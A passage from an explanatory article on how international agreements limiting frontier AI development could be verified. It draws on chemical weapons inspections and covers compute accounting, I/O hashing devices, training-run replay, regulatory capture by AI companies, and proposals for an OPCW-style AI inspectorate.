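- whether the company produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims
- whether those models obey the rules, for instance by passing a safety test
- whether known data centres have done any undeclared work
- whether anyone has a hidden data centre or a large hidden collection of chips

Much of the inspectors' work would be accounting. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips. Its owner declares that for 90 days it used 12,000 for a permitted training run and 6,000 to serve customers, and left 2,000 idle. If power readings show that the idle chips were running at full load, 180,000 chip-days of computing are unaccounted for. Inspectors could question the company about them as they would question a chemical plant's operator about a missing tonne of precursor.

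Power readings show how heavily the chips were used but not what they computed. To learn that, inspectors may need to check the company's code, data and weights. Managed access is harder at an AI company than at a chemical plant, because the file that inspectors need to see to confirm compliance may itself be a trade secret.

Researchers hope to solve this by having a secure computer examine the files and report only whether the company complied. In one method Ansari describes, the company regularly saves copies of the weights during training and records which data it used. Inspectors choose part of the run, and a computer that both sides trust repeats it. If the result does not match the company's next saved copy, the company may have lied about the training.

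*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching devices to every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. Each device would record hashes of the data, short codes that are computed from it but do not reveal its contents. An auditor could later choose a hash and require the company to send the original data to a secure facility. If the company sent different data, its hash would not match the recorded one.

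Military work would complicate inspections of AI data centres, as it did in the chemical weapons talks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends building the centres away from sensitive military installations. This would be much easier before construction than after a treaty.

### What remains untested

Ansari rates physical inspection of data centres as ready to use, but most of the tools for checking a company's computing without exposing its secrets are still at the research stage. He estimates that developing chips that reliably measure their own use would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of them into service would take another four years.

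Other methods work only when companies cooperate. Software has used data on power and chip use to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a company trying to disguise its work. Cankaya and colleagues had only estimated the cost of a demonstration device, at roughly the pay of a small engineering team for a few months plus some inexpensive parts.

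Baker and colleagues believe that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. In their working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, they also conclude that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until research advances. Special chips are also limited because they provide no information about data centres that don't use them, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out.

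Interviews and whistleblower programmes are closer to ready because they need little new technology. They work best when many employees know about a violation and at least one is willing to report it. They would be less useful against a small, loyal team, or against a project that used AI to do most of the research.

Inspectors would also have to detect violations quickly, because if they discovered a forbidden model after training, they might never know whether they had found every copy. The OPCW can watch a country destroy its nerve agent, but no one has a reliable way to confirm that a company has deleted all copies of a model. Barnett notes that the weights of leading open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

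A company could switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that they had no power, a simple check that would reveal almost no secrets. Barnett considers this a last resort because it would stop the company from serving customers. Companies therefore have a commercial interest in helping to develop methods that don't interrupt their service.

Chemical companies hosted trial inspections before the Chemical Weapons Convention was finished. AI companies could set aside part of a data centre for similar trials, and Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary pilot programmes. Governments would need to let independent experts try to cheat in these trials, since a trial with a cooperative host shows only that the procedure works when everyone is honest.

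### Industry help and regulatory capture

Large AI companies have expertise that governments need, and they may support strict rules if the rules bind their competitors too. Multinational companies would also benefit from one set of tests instead of different tests in every country. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects this to encourage companies to support common standards.

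Chip makers could gain from verification too. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how foreign customers used its chips, it might be able to replace some broad export bans with narrower limits. Nvidia could then have a reason to support inspections even though it dislikes restrictions on sales.

The same companies could weaken a ban while helping to write it. They might define human direction so loosely that nominal approval would count, or propose a size threshold just above their own next model. These choices would look technical, and a government without its own experts might not recognise their effect.

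Barnett expects companies to lobby against serious restraint because their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and could profit enormously from it. He also fears companies will use AI to influence public opinion. Companies and executives spent money on both sides of the 2026 elections, which supports his view that they will try to shape policy but does not show that they will always oppose restrictions.

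Regulation can also protect large companies from new competitors. Belfield proposes that only developers who accept government oversight be able to accumulate the chips for a frontier training run. He argues that compliance would add little to the cost of such a run. But if compliance cost $20 million, it would add 2 percent to a $1 billion project and 20 percent to a $100 million one.

A high threshold would spare most small developers this burden. But regulators may have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, which would bring in the companies they had meant to exempt. Ansari warns that established companies could use control over compute to hold back academic and open-source research.

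A rule can be good even if a large company supports it. The CMA's 1991 proposal for wider inspections served its members, but it would also have strengthened the treaty. Governments should be more suspicious of a rule that burdens only the company's rivals, or whose definitions the company wrote without independent review.

They must also decide whether to accept a flawed rule now or wait for a better one. Barnett thinks company influence can be reversed but that creating a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo, which favours acting early. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. But weak systems do not always get stronger, and the BWC still has no inspectors. An early AI agreement would be more likely to improve if it set a date for reviewing its thresholds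 and gave inspectors some powers from the start.

### Proposals to copy the OPCW

Several researchers want an international AI inspectorate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the CWC and the OPCW as models because they govern equipment with both harmful and legitimate uses. Belfield prefers to start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, though he also mentions the OPCW. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes another proposal, in which the United Nations would bring governments together to create an AI agency by 2028.

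In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database of 33 arms control treaties to design an inspectorate. They found that 47 percent of the compliance mechanisms in treaties among many countries used inspectors from an international institution, compared with 5 percent in treaties between two countries. These percentages reflect what governments chose and don't measure which kind of inspector works better.

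The proposed inspectorate would borrow the OPCW's institutional structure, especially its cooperation with industry. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked unusual. These inspections could start automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This would address a serious weakness of the CWC, whose members have never requested a challenge inspection.

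Automatic triggers could create too much work, however. If inspectors monitored 500 data centres and each produced one false alarm every 1,000 days, they would have about 180 false alarms a year, almost as many as the OPCW's yearly industry inspections. Companies would also complain that a faulty sensor could damage their reputation. Drug companies raised the same concern about visits that required little evidence.

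Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify three reasons AI would be harder to inspect than weapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous instead of looking for a banned substance. They would earn perhaps $80,000 to $130,000 a year at present OPCW and IAEA rates, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection methods would also need constant revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

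The contrast with chemistry is slightly overstated, since CWC inspectors also have to judge whether a facility has a legitimate chemical for a legitimate purpose. The pay gap is a more serious problem, because an inspectorate that could not hire enough experts might borrow them from the companies it inspected, or employ people who hoped to work for those companies later.

Belfield expects frontier AI rules to cover only five to ten very large companies, whereas the OPCW can inspect thousands of chemical plants. AI inspectors would therefore have an advantage, because they could be stationed permanently at the largest data centres instead of visiting once every few years. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by having 30 American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. However, those inspectors only had to check what left through the gate, which would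 not be enough at a data centre because a forbidden model could be sent out over a cable.

No inspectorate can make a powerful country comply. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) notes that Russia blocked tougher action against Syria in the UN Security Council after Syria broke the CWC. The United States and China lead AI development, and both can veto the Council's decisions. An AI agreement would therefore need penalties that its members could apply without the Council.

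The CWC's trade penalties may be the most useful part to copy. Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced AI chips only if they meet the new agency's standards. Companies in a country that stayed out would lose access to the equipment they most need, so they would have a strong reason to support joining. The penalty would lose its force if more countries learned to make advanced chips, and Ansari thinks the present concentration of chip production could break down between about 2032 and 2036. Belfield's plan also requires the United States to sell chips to any country that complies, including China. The export ban that Anthropic and OpenAI support would rule out that offer for as long as the ban was in force.
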